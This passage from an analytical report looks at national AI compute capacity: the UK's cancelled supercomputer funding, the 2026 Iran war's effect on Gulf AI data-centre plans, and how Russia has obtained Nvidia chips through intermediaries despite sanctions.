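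The delay is 24 months if measured from the end of 2025, the latest date that would have met the original target. But that target was doubtful. The current schedule allows about sixteen months between opening the bidding and switching on the machine. At that pace, the old project would have had to open bidding in August 2024, the month it was canceled. If the government had needed until early 2025 to open bidding, the delay due to the cancellation would be closer to 18 months.

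The table applies Epoch AI's 3.3-fold yearly growth in world AI compute to a machine of fixed size that arrives late.

| Assumption | Delay | Growth in world AI compute | Machine's share of the world total, compared with arriving on time |
|---|---|---|---|
| The project lost only the months without funding | 10 months | 2.7-fold | 37 percent |
| Bidding would have opened in early 2025 | 18 months | 6-fold | 17 percent |
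| The machine would have started at the end of 2025 | 24 months | 11-fold | 9 percent |

Restoring the money later does not restore a country's relative position, because the same machine is then a much smaller share of the world's computing power. A late buyer gets newer chips, which usually do more for each pound, but the gain is hard to see at Edinburgh. The original £800 million was for an exascale machine, while the National Audit Office expects the new one to reach exascale only in the best case. The new budget also includes five years of operation, so the two sums may not cover the same things. Parsons sees one benefit in the delay, which is that scientists have had time to adapt their software to machines built around graphics processors, like the new one.

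The comparison with world AI compute fits the AIRR better than it fits Edinburgh's general-purpose machine. Isambard-AI had the same number of chips in April 2026 as at its launch nine months earlier. At Epoch AI's rate, world compute grew about 2.4-fold in that time, so the machine's share fell by almost three-fifths. It fell much less in the Top500 list of supercomputers, from 11th in November 2025 to 15th a year later, according to *The AI Research Resource and the UK's compute needs* (Salmon, 2026). But operators enter that list voluntarily, so it can miss some of the fastest machines.

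Britain's public machines would fall behind the world's even if they met the 2030 target. Twentyfold growth in five years is about 1.8-fold a year. If world compute kept growing 3.3-fold a year, it would increase almost 400-fold over the same period, and the AIRR's share would fall to about a twentieth of its 2025 level. The canceled £1.3 billion would not have prevented this, because it would have raised capacity once without changing Britain's growth rate, which was already slower than the world's.

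### Who lost computing time

Academic scientists who run large simulations lost the most. UK Research and Innovation (UKRI), the state research funder, believed that only an exascale machine could resolve some scientific questions, and research on those questions now has to wait or move abroad. UKRI also scheduled ARCHER2 to close in November 2026, thirteen months before its replacement starts. Parsons called that decision inexplicable. UKRI's chief executive, Ian Chapman, told the Public Accounts Committee that users should see no gap because smaller machines would together provide more capacity than ARCHER2. One of them, Mary Coombs in northwest England, is rated at 24.4 petaflops, compared with 19.5 for ARCHER2. British researchers can also use large European machines such as Jupiter in Germany. Everyday research will probably continue without much trouble, but several small machines cannot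 do the work of one very large one.

The harm to academic AI research is harder to find in the first year. According to Salmon, an official evaluation by the consultants London Economics counted 414 projects from 43 universities on the AIRR and found that it had enough capacity for its users during the period studied. Demand has since begun to strain capacity, partly because Sovereign AI, a government-backed venture fund, gives start-ups time on the machines. The missing £500 million probably matters more in 2026 than it did in 2024.

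The cut barely affected leading private laboratories. Google DeepMind, the best known in Britain, uses its parent company's computers. Kyle told the Lords committee that companies had pledged over £24 billion for AI projects at a government investment summit two months after the cut. The Compute Roadmap puts private investment in British AI data centers at £44 billion over the year to July 2025. Many of these pledges may not be fulfilled, but a tenth of the £44 billion would still be more than three times the canceled sum. Mian expected private firms to pay for the vast majority of Britain's high-performance computing, and saw the lack of very large sites as the main difficulty.

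The canceled AIRR funding was also too small to produce a leading model. If about £300 million paid for Isambard-AI and Dawn, another £500 million at the same price would have bought roughly 9,000 more H100-class chips. Reflection AI used more chips than that, and newer ones, for a single late stage of training its Beam model. Britain's public computing budget is therefore a poor guide to how good the country's best models will be, though it is a better guide to how many people outside large companies can train or study models.

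The consultancy Technopolis estimates that national programs meet around 15 percent of Britain's demand for advanced compute, Salmon reports. The true share of AI computing is probably much smaller. Technopolis also puts current demand at 33 to 40 billion H100-hours a year, while Isambard-AI can supply about 48 million, or less than 0.2 percent, if every chip runs all year. The two estimates may measure different things, and Technopolis warns that its survey probably overrepresents people who already use national machines.

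Start-ups are the most likely route from public compute to commercial capability. Mian told the committee that computing is often by far their largest cost, and they can use Isambard-AI largely free of charge. About two-fifths of all AIRR users said access had led to new innovations, products or services. There was no comparison group of similar teams without access, so it is unclear how many of these users would have developed anyway on rented chips.

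## The Gulf states' AI plans after the 2026 Iran war

Britain's AI program lost only funding, which was promised again within a year. The Gulf states lost both export income and their reputation for safety after the United States and Israel began bombing Iran on February 28, 2026. Iran all but closed the Strait of Hormuz, the only sea route out of the Persian Gulf. It also fired missiles and drones at neighbors that host American forces, and hit several commercial data centers. Even so, by December the United Arab Emirates (UAE) had finished the first buildings of its largest AI campus, and Saudi Arabia was still adding chips.

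### What the programs had promised

The largest project was in the UAE. The U.S. Department of Commerce's *UAE and US Presidents attend the unveiling of Phase 1* (2025) describes a 5-gigawatt campus in Abu Dhabi, beginning with 1 gigawatt. G42, an AI firm controlled by the UAE's national security adviser, leads the project. The first gigawatt, a $30 billion cluster called Stargate UAE, is for OpenAI. The UAE agreed to cut its AI ties with China and invest in American data centers in return for access to Nvidia's chips, according to *UAE revises AI data center plan after Iranian attacks, sources say* (2026), a Reuters report in The Straits Times.

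Saudi Arabia pursues its AI plans mainly through Humain, a company backed by its sovereign wealth fund. Qatar's fund had agreed to a $20 billion data center partnership with the investment firm Brookfield. CSIS's *What the Iran War Is Costing Joint Gulf-U.S. Ambitions for AI* puts the three countries' pledges of US-linked technology investment at roughly $2.5 trillion and their planned AI capacity at 8 to 10 gigawatts. It also lists up to 600,000 Nvidia chips for Humain.

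The $2.5 trillion in pledges is a poor guide to what anyone would build. The sovereign funds of Saudi Arabia, the UAE, Qatar and Kuwait hold a little over $5 trillion, according to Epoch AI's *What does the war in Iran mean for AI?* (2026), so the pledges equal almost half of their assets. Epoch AI estimates that tens of billions of dollars of Gulf money actually go into AI each year. At $50 billion a year, investing $2.5 trillion would take fifty years, though the pledges cover more than AI.

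The chip and gigawatt figures are more concrete, but they probably describe the same plan in different units. EconoTimes' *HUMAIN Plans Up to 84 Megawatts of AI Capacity With NVIDIA* (2026) describes a later expansion of about 27,000 chips, or 3.1 kilowatts per chip at the full 84 megawatts. At that rate, 600,000 chips would need about 1.9 gigawatts. Soliman's *The Impact of the Iran War on the Gulf's Grand AI Plans* (2026), an analysis for the Middle East Institute in Washington, gives the same figure as Humain's target for 2030.

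Very little of this capacity existed when the war began. Construction of the UAE campus had started in 2025, and its first 200 megawatts, 4 percent of its planned total, were due in 2026. Comparing the Gulf's capacity in December with the planned 8 to 10 gigawatts therefore wouldn't show the war's effect, because the gap predates the war.

### The loss of oil and gas income

According to CSIS, Iraq, Kuwait, Saudi Arabia and the UAE together lost about 6.7 million barrels a day of export capacity because of the closure. Even at $70 a barrel, that is about $470 million a day, so three months of losses would roughly equal the Gulf's annual investment in AI. Iranian strikes also stopped liquefied natural gas (LNG) production at Ras Laffan in Qatar.

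The loss was uneven. Saudi Arabia and the UAE have pipelines that bypass the strait, and in April they were still exporting over 5 million barrels a day through them. CSIS cites a Goldman Sachs projection that a prolonged conflict could shrink the economies of Kuwait and Qatar by as much as 14 percent each, compared with about 3 percent for Saudi Arabia and 5 percent for the UAE. Most of the planned AI capacity was in Saudi Arabia and the UAE, the two countries with the smallest projected losses.

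The shock also came in waves. After a ceasefire in April and a preliminary deal in June, oil prices briefly fell back to their pre-war level, as The Straits Times' *Oil back to pre-war levels, as US reassures Gulf allies* (2026) reported. Fighting resumed in July, and Arab News' *US reimposes its blockade on Iran after Tehran’s attacks on ships* (2026) describes new Iranian strikes on countries that host American forces.

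By October, Gulf oil exports had recovered to 18.4 million barrels a day, 26 percent below the prewar level, according to International Energy Agency figures in *Gulf Oil Exports Recover as Hormuz Shipping Struggles* (Schuler, 2026). North Sea crude peaked that month at $136 a barrel and then fell to about $93. At $93, the smaller volume earns as much as the old volume did at $69. Total Gulf oil income may therefore have been close to normal by November. But exports of refined products and liquefied petroleum gas were still at half their old level, and a high oil price does little to offset the damage to Qatar's gas plants.

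The war also raised the cost of capital, though it is hard to say by how much. Moody's downgraded Bahrain's credit outlook. *AI & Data Centers* (2026), a June briefing by the consultancy The Asia Group, notes that interest rates had been expected to fall but might now rise because central banks faced higher inflation. This makes data centers more expensive to finance everywhere, including in countries that sell no oil.

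### The physical danger

In March, Iranian drones damaged two Amazon data centers in the UAE and one in Bahrain. Banking and payments failed across the region, and Amazon advised customers to consider moving their work out of the Middle East. In July, Iran announced missile strikes on two more Amazon sites in Bahrain, and satellite images showed damage at both (Bloomberg, 2026, carried in Arabic by the Saudi newspaper Al-Eqtisadiah). Amazon's local cloud services were still disrupted in September.

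None of these was a large AI facility, but in April Iran's armed forces released a video that named Stargate UAE as a potential target and showed a map of its supposed location. The real site is near Al Dhafra Air Base, which hosts American troops and which Iran has attacked during the war.

Soliman cites the Gulf's air defenses to argue that protecting data centers is feasible. By May 6, Iran had launched 2,201 ballistic missiles and 5,208 drones. About 95 percent failed to hit anything, but there were 403 impacts. If each drone independently has a 5 percent chance of getting through, an attack with 40 drones has an 87 percent chance of at least one hit. A single hit may do limited damage to a site several miles across, but it can interrupt power or cooling, and the owners need the site to work for a decade or more.

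A fall in oil income limits what the Gulf governments can spend. Physical danger matters more to foreign cloud companies, their insurers and their staff, and it would remain even if oil income recovered completely. CSIS asks how a company's board could justify a ten-year commitment in a region under missile attack. Law360's *How Iran War Is Complicating Middle East Data Center Deals* reports that investment has continued, but that negotiators now closely examine force majeure clauses, which excuse a party from its obligations after events such as war.

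### Why Epoch AI expected slower building but no collapse

On April 10, two days after the first ceasefire, Epoch AI published its analysis of what would happen to AI if the strait stayed closed for many more months. It traced the supply chain for compute from chip factories to investors.

The chip factories matter most, because TSMC in Taiwan makes nearly all leading AI chips and South Korea makes much of the memory. About 20 percent of the world's LNG normally passes through the Strait of Hormuz, and losing it raised gas prices in Europe and Asia by about 70 percent. Taiwan, South Korea and Japan get 30 to 40 percent of their electricity from gas. But TSMC spent about $3 billion on electricity in 2024, less than 3 percent of its revenue. If its power became 70 percent more expensive, its operating margin, which is above 50 percent, would fall by about 2 percentage points. Epoch AI concludes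 that power prices would have to rise well over tenfold to threaten production.

This reasoning applies to high prices but not to blackouts. Taiwan gets around half its power from LNG and has less than two weeks of strategic reserves, according to the entrepreneur Tony Pan in *What war in the Middle East means for AI*, an opinion article on the World Economic Forum's website. Epoch AI expected Taiwan and South Korea to ration other customers first, and the United States to make sure that Taiwan got enough gas. That is plausible, but it relies on a judgment about governments that the cost calculation does not support.

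Helium caused the most alarm. Chip factories use it to cool wafers, and about a third of the world's supply comes from the Gulf, mainly Qatar. Epoch AI expected chipmakers to outbid other buyers because helium is a tiny part of a chip's cost. According to Axios' *Supply chain cracks constrain AI boom*, Moody's warned that damage at Ras Laffan would prevent helium production from restarting immediately even if the strait reopened. By late June, helium prices had risen by 40 to 100 percent, but the Asia Group thought the fears were overstated in the near term because chipmakers had long-term contracts, stockpiles and recycling systems.

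The next concern was the price of electricity for data centers. An H100 uses about $1,000 of electricity a year at American prices and brings in over $15,000 in rent. A 70 percent rise in the power price would take less than 5 percent of that income, so nobody would switch off a finished data center. Planned data centers are more vulnerable, and Epoch AI thought a 10 to 20 percent rise in total costs could stop some projects in Europe and Asia. American data centers were better protected because US terminals were already exporting as much gas as they could, which meant foreign buyers could not bid up the American price.

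Epoch AI saw the loss of Gulf capital as the highest risk, but it expected a slowdown rather than a collapse because Gulf money is a small share of AI spending. The industry may soon spend over $1 trillion a year, mostly from the cash flows of large American technology companies and from bond markets. Losing $50 billion a year from the Gulf would reduce that by about 5 percent. OpenAI and Anthropic would be hurt more than Google or Microsoft because they rely much more on outside investors.

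The analysis deliberately left out wider economic effects, which the Asia Group considers the greater danger. Aluminum was 20 to 30 percent more expensive than a year earlier, and copper and diesel costs were also rising. The five largest technology companies were spending about 90 percent of their operating cash flow on investment, which left them little room to absorb higher costs.

### Would the plans survive?

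Soliman argues that they would because sovereign funds can wait decades for a return, the Gulf has abundant energy, and it is close to users in South Asia and East Africa. A signal takes 25 to 40 milliseconds to travel from the Gulf to South Asia and back, compared with 150 to 200 from the American East Coast. He also points to Taiwan, where the chip industry grew despite decades of Chinese threats.

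The argument from capital is the best of these. The advantage in energy costs is less certain, since Amelia Michael of GovAI, cited by Epoch AI, finds that power costs more in the UAE than in the United States. Shorter network delays matter for voice and other instant services, but hardly for an AI agent that works for an hour. The comparison with Taiwan is of little use for predicting how investors behave after an attack, because China has threatened Taiwan's factories but not bombed them.

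Pan expected "a lasting slowdown and a repricing of risk", with investment moving to places that are safer and easier to insure. Joseph Farsakh, writing for CSIS, worried that foreign engineers would leave and that Gulf rulers now wonder whether their alliance with Washington made them targets. Yet he thought this was unlikely to redirect their technology investment, and Pan did not expect the Gulf's AI ambitions to end. They disagree with Soliman mainly over how much extra foreign partners will demand for taking part. Gulf governments can pay for buildings and power stations, but they need American companies to supply the chips and rent the capacity. Winston Ma, an investor and New York University professor, told Bloomberg that without long-term commitments from those companies, the projects could become high-tech real estate with no servers.

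### The record to December 2026

| Project | Plan before the war | Position in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| UAE campus, first 200 megawatts | Running in 2026 | Buildings finished, commissioning under way |
| UAE campus, later phases | One site in Abu Dhabi | Likely to be spread over several sites |
| Humain's Nvidia chips | Up to 600,000 | Expansion of about 27,000 announced, starting in late 2026 |
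| Qatar and Brookfield | $20 billion partnership | Brookfield confirmed in spring that it would go ahead |

The UAE came close to its original schedule. Telecompaper's *G42 reaches key construction milestones at UAE-US AI campus* reports that two buildings for the first 200 megawatts are complete and beginning testing before they go into service. At Humain's 3.1 kilowatts per chip, they could hold about 64,000 chips, almost twelve times as many as Britain's Isambard-AI. The developer had promised to have them running by the end of the year, so any delay so far is probably only months. The developer was also about to finish a 100-megawatt data center in Ajman, according to Nagraj's *UAE–US AI Campus* (2026).

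The war has changed the later phases more. Six people familiar with the plans told Reuters that the UAE was revising them, and four said the single campus would probably become a network of sites around the country. Officials were considering air defenses, blast-resistant concrete, backup cooling, and underground halls for the most sensitive data. G42 replied that work was progressing as planned. Reuters could not establish what the changes would cost or how long they would take. Several sites are harder to destroy than one, but they need more grid connections and guards, and they make it harder to train one large model. Power may be a limit in any case, because the full project could use as much as a quarter of the UAE's current demand (Zanon, 2026, *UAE's AI power advantage faces its biggest test yet*).

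Saudi Arabia has started more AI projects than it has finished. AMD chips are serving customers there, and Humain and its partners plan to add up to 250 megawatts from 2027, according to Evertiq's *AMD Instinct AI infrastructure goes live in Saudi Arabia* (2026). MEED's *Humain and DataVolt start Oxagon data centre work* (2026) reported in September that builders had begun the first 100 megawatts of a planned 1.5-gigawatt campus on the Red Sea coast. In October, Humain invited bids for another 100 megawatts in Riyadh. The 27,000 Nvidia chips are 4.5 percent of the 600,000. Of their 84 megawatts, 50 are for an unnamed American customer, according to The National's *Saudi Arabia's Humain expands Nvidia deal with 84MW AI computing plan* (2026). This is good evidence that some foreign companies will still rent computing capacity in the Gulf, but it also means much of the new compute in Saudi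 Arabia will not be for Saudi use.

Humain's finances are harder to interpret. In November a Saudi state fund agreed to lend it up to $667 million, of which $293 million is for chips and the rest for grid connections, according to Nexithon Technologies' *Saudi Arabia Finances the Grid Before the GPUs* (2026). Humain was also seeking $2.5 billion from Saudi and foreign investors. The loans come from a framework that both sides signed in January, before the war, so they do not necessarily mean that the government has run short of money. There is no clear sign that state money has dried up, but no one has shown that the sovereign funds avoided cutting their AI budgets.

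Epoch AI's largest worry, a fall in Gulf investment in foreign AI companies, has not come true so far. In July, after the fighting had resumed, Abu Dhabi's MGX raised $49 billion for one of the largest AI funds ever, and Bloomberg still counted Gulf state-backed investors among the main supporters of OpenAI and Anthropic. The $49 billion is as much as the Gulf might invest in AI in a year, but MGX raised it for deals over a longer period, and some of it may come from investors elsewhere. An adviser to the Gulf's data center operators told Bloomberg that local investors were undeterred, but that some international investors preferred to wait before investing in the region.

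Soliman was therefore right that the Gulf governments would keep building, and Pan was at least partly right about the cost of risk, which now includes paying for missile interceptors. But the finished buildings are a weak test of either view, because the UAE had begun them before the war. Projects that had not started construction by then will be a better test, because their foreign partners could still withdraw.

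Two other developments make the war's effect hard to isolate. In 2026 the Trump administration eased its export rules for the UAE so that G42 and certain other companies could buy advanced chips without asking Washington each time, which may have offset some of the harm. Delays were also common in the United States. The Asia Group cites an April Bloomberg report that about half of the American data centers planned for 2026 faced delay or cancellation, largely because transformers and switchgear can take years to arrive. A Gulf project that opens six months late might have been just as late without the war. The plan to disperse the UAE campus is easier to attribute to the war, because officials began their review soon after the first Iranian missile and drone attacks, and a shortage of money would not have led them to look for sites inside mountains.

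## How Russia has obtained AI chips since the 2022 sanctions

Russia lost its legal suppliers of AI chips soon after it invaded Ukraine in February 2022, whereas the Gulf states could still buy Nvidia chips legally during Iran's missile attacks on them. Since the invasion, Russian companies have bought American AI chips mainly through intermediaries in other countries. They have continued to get chips in small numbers, but the supply seems to have shrunk again in 2026.

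### What stopped in 2022

The United States banned sales of semiconductors and other high-tech goods to Russia. The ban also covered certain foreign products made with American equipment, software or designs, which matters because TSMC makes Nvidia's chips in Taiwan. South Korea, Taiwan and Japan promptly imposed their own bans, according to a late 2025 Wall Street Journal article republished by the Greek newspaper To Vima. Russian companies could no longer buy directly from Nvidia the latest graphics processors (GPUs), the type of chip most AI developers use.

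Russian chip designers also lost their manufacturer when TSMC, which had made some of their leading chips, stopped exporting to Russia. This probably hurt Russian AI less than losing Nvidia did. The best-known Russian designs were general-purpose processors, while the country's supercomputers use older Nvidia chips, according to the Reuters report *Kazakhstan boosts AI co-operation with Russia* (AsiaOne, 2026).

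Russian factories could not replace TSMC because they had little capacity before the war and sanctions cut off the materials and components they needed. Russian chipmakers now aim to produce 28-nanometer chips by 2030, while American chipmakers are moving to 2 nanometers. These numbers are names for manufacturing generations, and smaller numbers mean that more transistors fit on a chip. Google's first AI chip, which it began using in 2015, was made at 28 nanometers and rated at 92 trillion 8-bit operations per second. If a Russian factory met the 2030 target and matched that design, it would need more than 20 chips to equal the rated output of one H100, which by then will be eight years old.

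In October 2026 an official working group proposed letting critical infrastructure and state information systems use foreign GPUs because there are no Russian ones, according to the technology news site CNews. The communications ministry replied that other agencies would have to agree first.

Sanctions did not remove the chips already in Russia. Reuters reports that the supercomputers Russia uses to train AI models date from before the war. But if world AI compute grows at the rate Epoch AI gives, a country that added no chips for four years would lose more than 99 percent of its share of that compute.

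### The fall in imports

The Journal analyzed United Nations trade data and found that Russia's imports of GPUs and other chips essential for AI were 84 percent lower in 2024 than before the war. China and Hong Kong supplied about 22 percent of these imports in 2021 and 92 percent in 2024.

It would be easy to conclude that China replaced the lost suppliers, but the two findings together suggest otherwise. Suppose Russia imported $100 worth of these chips before the war. About $22 worth came from China and Hong Kong and $78 worth from everywhere else. By 2024 the total was $16, of which nearly $15 came from China and Hong Kong and a little over $1 from elsewhere. Imports from China and Hong Kong therefore fell by about a third, while direct imports from the rest of the world almost disappeared. (This assumes that the Journal measured the 84 percent in money and compared 2024 with 2021.)

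The share is also based on where chips were shipped from, regardless of who made them. An Nvidia GPU that a Hong Kong trader sends to Moscow counts toward the 92 percent, so the figure does not show that Russia has switched to Chinese chips.

The 84 percent figure is good evidence that imports fell steeply, but weak evidence of how much AI compute arrived. The Journal did not name the customs categories it used. A category that includes data-center GPUs generally also includes gaming cards and ordinary computer parts, and a GPU inside a finished server may count as a computer. Russia also stopped publishing detailed trade statistics in 2022, so UN data for later years rely mostly on what exporting countries report. If an exporter declares a chip for a buyer in Central Asia who then forwards it to Russia, it would not appear as a Russian import.

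The figure covers one year's purchases, not all the chips in use. In 2024, Russian buyers were still buying much less than before the war, while buyers elsewhere were buying much more. The effect appears to be slower growth in Russia's stock of chips rather than a smaller stock.

### What $108 million of Nvidia goods could buy

Much of Russia's gray-market compute (chips or computing time obtained outside authorized channels) arrives through parallel imports, which are genuine goods brought in without the maker's permission. Russian law has allowed parallel imports of many products since 2022. The sales may still break American or European law, so the foreign supplier takes most of the legal risk.

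The most detailed evidence on this trade comes from Yle, Finland's public broadcaster, which published an analysis of customs records in December 2026. More than 300 companies, most of them registered in China, had supplied Nvidia products to Russia since 2022, according to NEWSru.co.il's *Yle* (2026). Other shipments went through the UAE, Thailand and Serbia. The shipments were worth $108 million in total, according to Morales's *At least 300 companies routed $108 million in Nvidia GPUs to Russia* (2026). Nvidia did not supply the goods to Russia directly, and most of the goods were on American and European sanctions lists, according to RBC-Ukraine's *Russia purchased more than €100 million worth of Nvidia chips* (2026). Nvidia did not answer Yle's question about how its chips keep reaching Russia.

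The average supplier handled about $360,000 worth of goods, less than one top AI server costs in the United States, and most companies made only one shipment. This makes the trade hard to stop, because sanctions, which now cover about 80 of the companies, may do little harm to a company that has already made its only delivery. Small, mostly one-time purchases are also a poor way to build a large computing cluster, which needs thousands of matching chips and the equipment to connect them. Yury Podorozhnyy, a former Russian technology executive who now lives in London, told the Journal that the crucial problem is buying chips at scale.

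As a rough estimate, $108 million could buy at most 3,600 H100-class data-center chips over almost five years, assuming each costs $30,000. That is about two-thirds as many as Britain installed in a single supercomputer, Isambard-AI.

The true number is almost certainly lower, because Nvidia also sells many smaller products. Morales notes that Jetson modules, which are small computers for drones and robots, have turned up in the wreckage of Russian weapons. They cost between a few hundred and a few thousand dollars and are of no use for training a large model. Nobody has published the share of the $108 million that was spent on data-center chips, so the table uses several possible shares. The last column uses a recent Russian price of $1 million for an AI server and assumes that the server holds eight chips, as is usual.

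| Share spent on data-center chips | Chips at $30,000 each | Chips at $125,000 each |
|---|---|---|
| All | 3,600 | 860 |
| Half | 1,800 | 430 |
| A quarter | 900 | 220 |

The $30,000 price probably fits most of the period better, since the million-dollar server dates from late 2026.

However, the customs records may leave out a lot. Analysts at Russia's TAdviser put the Russian market for GPU-based AI accelerators at 62.7 billion rubles (roughly $750 million) in 2025, according to Tom's Hardware's *While the U.S. flip-flops on chip sanctions* (2026). That single year's figure is seven times Yle's total. Resellers' markups and other makers' chips explain part of the gap. TAdviser also seems to define AI accelerators broadly. Nvidia cards made up about 84 percent of units sold, and the most popular was the RTX 4060, a gaming card that launched at about $300. Other companies build and brand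 most such cards, so a search for Nvidia goods in customs records could easily miss them. It could also miss goods that entered from Kazakhstan or another member of Russia's customs union.

The recorded money could therefore have bought at most 3,600 chips, but Russia may have obtained more than that. If data-center chips at $60,000 each made up a fifth of TAdviser's market, Russian companies would have bought 2,500 of them in 2025, less than half the number in Isambard-AI.

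### Whether the gray market grew or shrank

In October 2026 Oleg Lyubimov, executive director of the Russian cloud company Selectel, told a conference that Nvidia servers for modern AI models cost Russian customers at least $1 million. According to *Серверы с NVIDIA для российского ИИ подорожали до миллиона долларов* (Antipov, 2026), similar systems cost $450,000 to $500,000 in the United States. Lyubimov attributed the higher price to Nvidia's closer export checks, which began in mid-2026. He said deliveries to Russia were still possible, but getting around the controls had become more expensive.

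A worldwide memory shortage had also raised server prices. Memory used to make up 20 to 25 percent of a server's cost, and its price had risen five- to sevenfold. That alone would make a server cost 1.8 to 2.5 times as much, which is enough to explain why the average Russian server price had more than doubled in a year. But American buyers also pay more for memory, so the extra half a million dollars for an AI server in Russia must come mostly from things specific to Russia, such as the risk of breaking sanctions, long chains of resellers, slow shipping and taxes.

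In a press release carried by CNews as *Российский бизнес ищет новые каналы поставок GPU-серверов* (2026), the Russian AI company Kodik reports that the number of GPU servers arriving by parallel import fell from thousands in 2024 to dozens in 2026, and that delivery now takes six months instead of two. If these figures are right, Russian companies are buying far fewer servers at a much higher price, which points to a fall in supply rather than growth in demand.

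Kodik's figures are its own, though, and they are hard to reconcile with other evidence. If "thousands" meant 2,000 servers with eight top chips each, Russia would have imported 16,000 such chips in 2024, almost three times as many as Isambard-AI has. They would have cost several times as much as all the Nvidia goods that Yle found in almost five years. Russia also still trains its models on prewar supercomputers, which would be strange after a purchase of that size. Kodik was probably counting many servers with only one or two modest GPUs. The fall to dozens is also puzzling if Nvidia tightened its checks only in mid-2026. Either imports were already falling before then, or Kodik exaggerates the drop.

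In November 2026 the YouTube channel Gamers Nexus reported that the illegal supply of Nvidia's H100 and H200 chips to Russia through China had been disrupted, according to RBC-Ukraine. Chinese intermediaries were running out of stock and urgently tried to order from an independent American company, which refused because of the risk of prosecution.

Recent growth in spending is weak evidence that more chips arrived in Russia. CNews reported in July 2026 that Russian server sales had risen by 30 percent in a year, to 180 billion rubles, but the number of servers sold had not changed, so the whole increase came from higher prices. TAdviser found that the accelerator market grew by about 20 percent in 2025, but it also measures the market in rubles, so that growth may reflect higher prices too.

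Rental prices are better evidence against a severe shortage. Lyubimov estimates that cloud prices in Russia rose by only 10 to 15 percent over the year. The head of a data-center association said this was because providers compete and many services still run on equipment bought earlier. Customers also cannot afford to pay much more. If he is right, rental prices will rise later, as providers replace their older equipment.

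Russia's industry and trade ministry made the shortage worse by ordering limits on component imports, which left data centers in particular short of memory and other equipment. By October officials were urgently working on exemptions, according to CNews. The gray market probably shrank between 2024 and 2026, but it is unclear how much of the decline was due to stricter American enforcement and how much to expensive memory and Russia's own rules.

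### Chinese chips

Sberbank, which develops the GigaChat models, has looked for chips it can get without American permission. In May 2026 Gref, its chief executive, said on state television that he hoped to run GigaChat on Chinese-made processors. He visited China that month to discuss access to the most advanced Chinese processors, but a person familiar with the talks told Reuters that they were inconclusive.

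Supply is probably a bigger obstacle than politics to Sberbank buying Chinese AI chips. At the start of 2025, Putin ordered the government and Sberbank to work with China on AI research. But Huawei, the most likely supplier, has very large orders to fill from Chinese companies. ByteDance, the owner of TikTok, committed $5.6 billion to one Huawei chip in 2026. That is more than five times the $1 billion a year that Gref once said Sberbank invested in AI, so Sberbank would be a fairly small customer.

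Russia may have to rely on China because of cost. Allen Maggard of C4ADS, a Washington nonprofit that studies global security, told Tom's Hardware that Russia's defense industry can afford Western chips for individual weapons for now, but that its civilian technology companies cannot. He saw no way for Russia to expand its computing capacity economically with Western hardware alone.

Some Russian firms already depend on Chinese partners. Tramplin Electronics markets a processor based on a design from China's Loongson. Element, Russia's largest chipmaker, has reportedly begun making chips in China for Chinese carmakers, and Sberbank bought 41.9 percent of it in January 2026. The two countries' chip industries are growing closer, but neither arrangement gives Russia a replacement for Nvidia's data-center chips.

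### Renting chips abroad

Russian companies can also try to use chips that stay in another country. Kazakhstan is an obvious choice because many Russian companies already operate there and it remains on good terms with the West. In October 2026 Freedom Holding, a large Kazakh financial group, announced an order for up to 300 servers with Nvidia's B300 chips, as part of a planned $2 billion AI hub. At eight chips per server, that is up to 2,400 chips, or two-thirds of the most that Yle's $108 million could have brought into Russia since 2022. Each B300 is also much more powerful than an H100.

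The following month, Kazakhstan's president, Kassym-Jomart Tokayev, told Putin that Sberbank and Yandex were welcome in the Kazakh market. But there is no public evidence that either company will use Freedom's chips. Freedom's founder, Timur Turlov, gave up his Russian citizenship in 2022 and cut his business links with Russia. Kazakhstan also has to consider its own AI plans, which depend on continued deliveries from Nvidia.

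On November 16, 2026, the US Commerce Department announced a rule on foreign data centers that rent computing power to companies from Russia, China and other restricted countries. Antipov explains that a supplier now needs a license to send AI chips to a data center if it knows the center gives such a company access to more than 12 million units of "total processing performance". A chip's total processing performance is its peak operations per second, in trillions, multiplied by the number of bits in each operation. An H100 scores about 15,800, so the threshold is roughly 760 H100s.

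Smaller rentals do not need a license under the new rule, though other export restrictions still apply. About 760 H100s are enough to adapt an open-weight model or run one for many customers. Training a leading model takes far more. One late stage of training Reflection AI's Beam used about fourteen times as many chips. The rule should therefore affect large training projects much more than everyday use of AI. The Commerce Department will judge license applications case by case, so the rule is not a complete ban. Data centers that already provide restricted customers with enough computing power to require a license have 90 days to obtain one.

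Russian specialists disagree about how well the rule will work. Nikita Tsaplin, head of the hosting company RUVDS, thinks it is technically impossible to identify every final user of rented computing power. The analyst Alexei Boyko expects renting to become harder and more expensive, but he expects some workarounds to survive. Tsaplin's stronger point is that a foreign data center may earn too little from Russian customers to risk losing access to new Nvidia and AMD chips. A project like Freedom's would have a lot to lose, because it has only just placed its first order.

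Russia has loosened its own rules on foreign computing. A decree that Putin signed shortly before the American rule allows the temporary use of computing power abroad to keep Russian information systems running. Such use requires a decision by a subcommission of the Russian Government Commission on Digital Development and the agreement of the FSB, Russia's domestic security service.

The decree looks more like an emergency measure than an AI policy. Antipov (2026), in *10% российских ЦОДов уйдут в резерв*, describes it as a way to move services abroad after an accident. That could keep a bank's app working, but it is a weak basis for training models because the permission is temporary and a developer needs to know that the chips will be available for months. Sberbank and Yandex have not said publicly whether they will move any services.

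### The drone strikes of October 2026

Putin signed the decree after Ukrainian drones attacked Russian data centers. The Sberbank and Yandex sites hit in October provided about 11 percent of the country's data-center capacity, according to The Moscow Times' *Russia’s AI Ambitions Take a Hit With Ukrainian Data Center Strikes* (2026). The companies restored most services within weeks, but full repairs could take up to six months. Yandex recovered about 97 percent of the affected cloud customers' data and permanently lost the rest.

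The drone strikes' effect is separate from that of sanctions, since they would have done the same damage to chips bought legally. Comparing Russia's compute before and after October 2026 without accounting for the strikes would overstate how much export controls contributed to any decline. The size of the loss to AI is uncertain because the 11 percent figure covers data centers of every kind, and the share of Russia's AI chips at the damaged sites could be much higher or lower.

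The decree may have reduced available capacity further, because it requires private data centers to keep 10 percent of their space and capacity in reserve. If the strikes removed 11 percent and every operator then set aside a tenth of what was left, customers would lose about 20 percent of the original capacity. The real reduction is probably smaller, because state-owned facilities are exempt, some capacity was presumably empty already, and the damaged sites are coming back into service.

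Electricity is another limit not caused by sanctions. Putin told Sberbank's AI conference in November that shortages of power, grid connections and complex components were becoming bottlenecks.

Sanctions make drone damage harder to repair. Amazon can order new servers for its damaged sites in the Gulf from its usual suppliers. A Russian company has to pay about twice the American price for a replacement Nvidia server and, if Kodik is right, wait six months for it. Replacing 100 of these servers would cost about $100 million, almost as much as the total value of the Nvidia goods that Yle traced to Russia since 2022.

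## What happened to Russia's AI models and researchers after 2022

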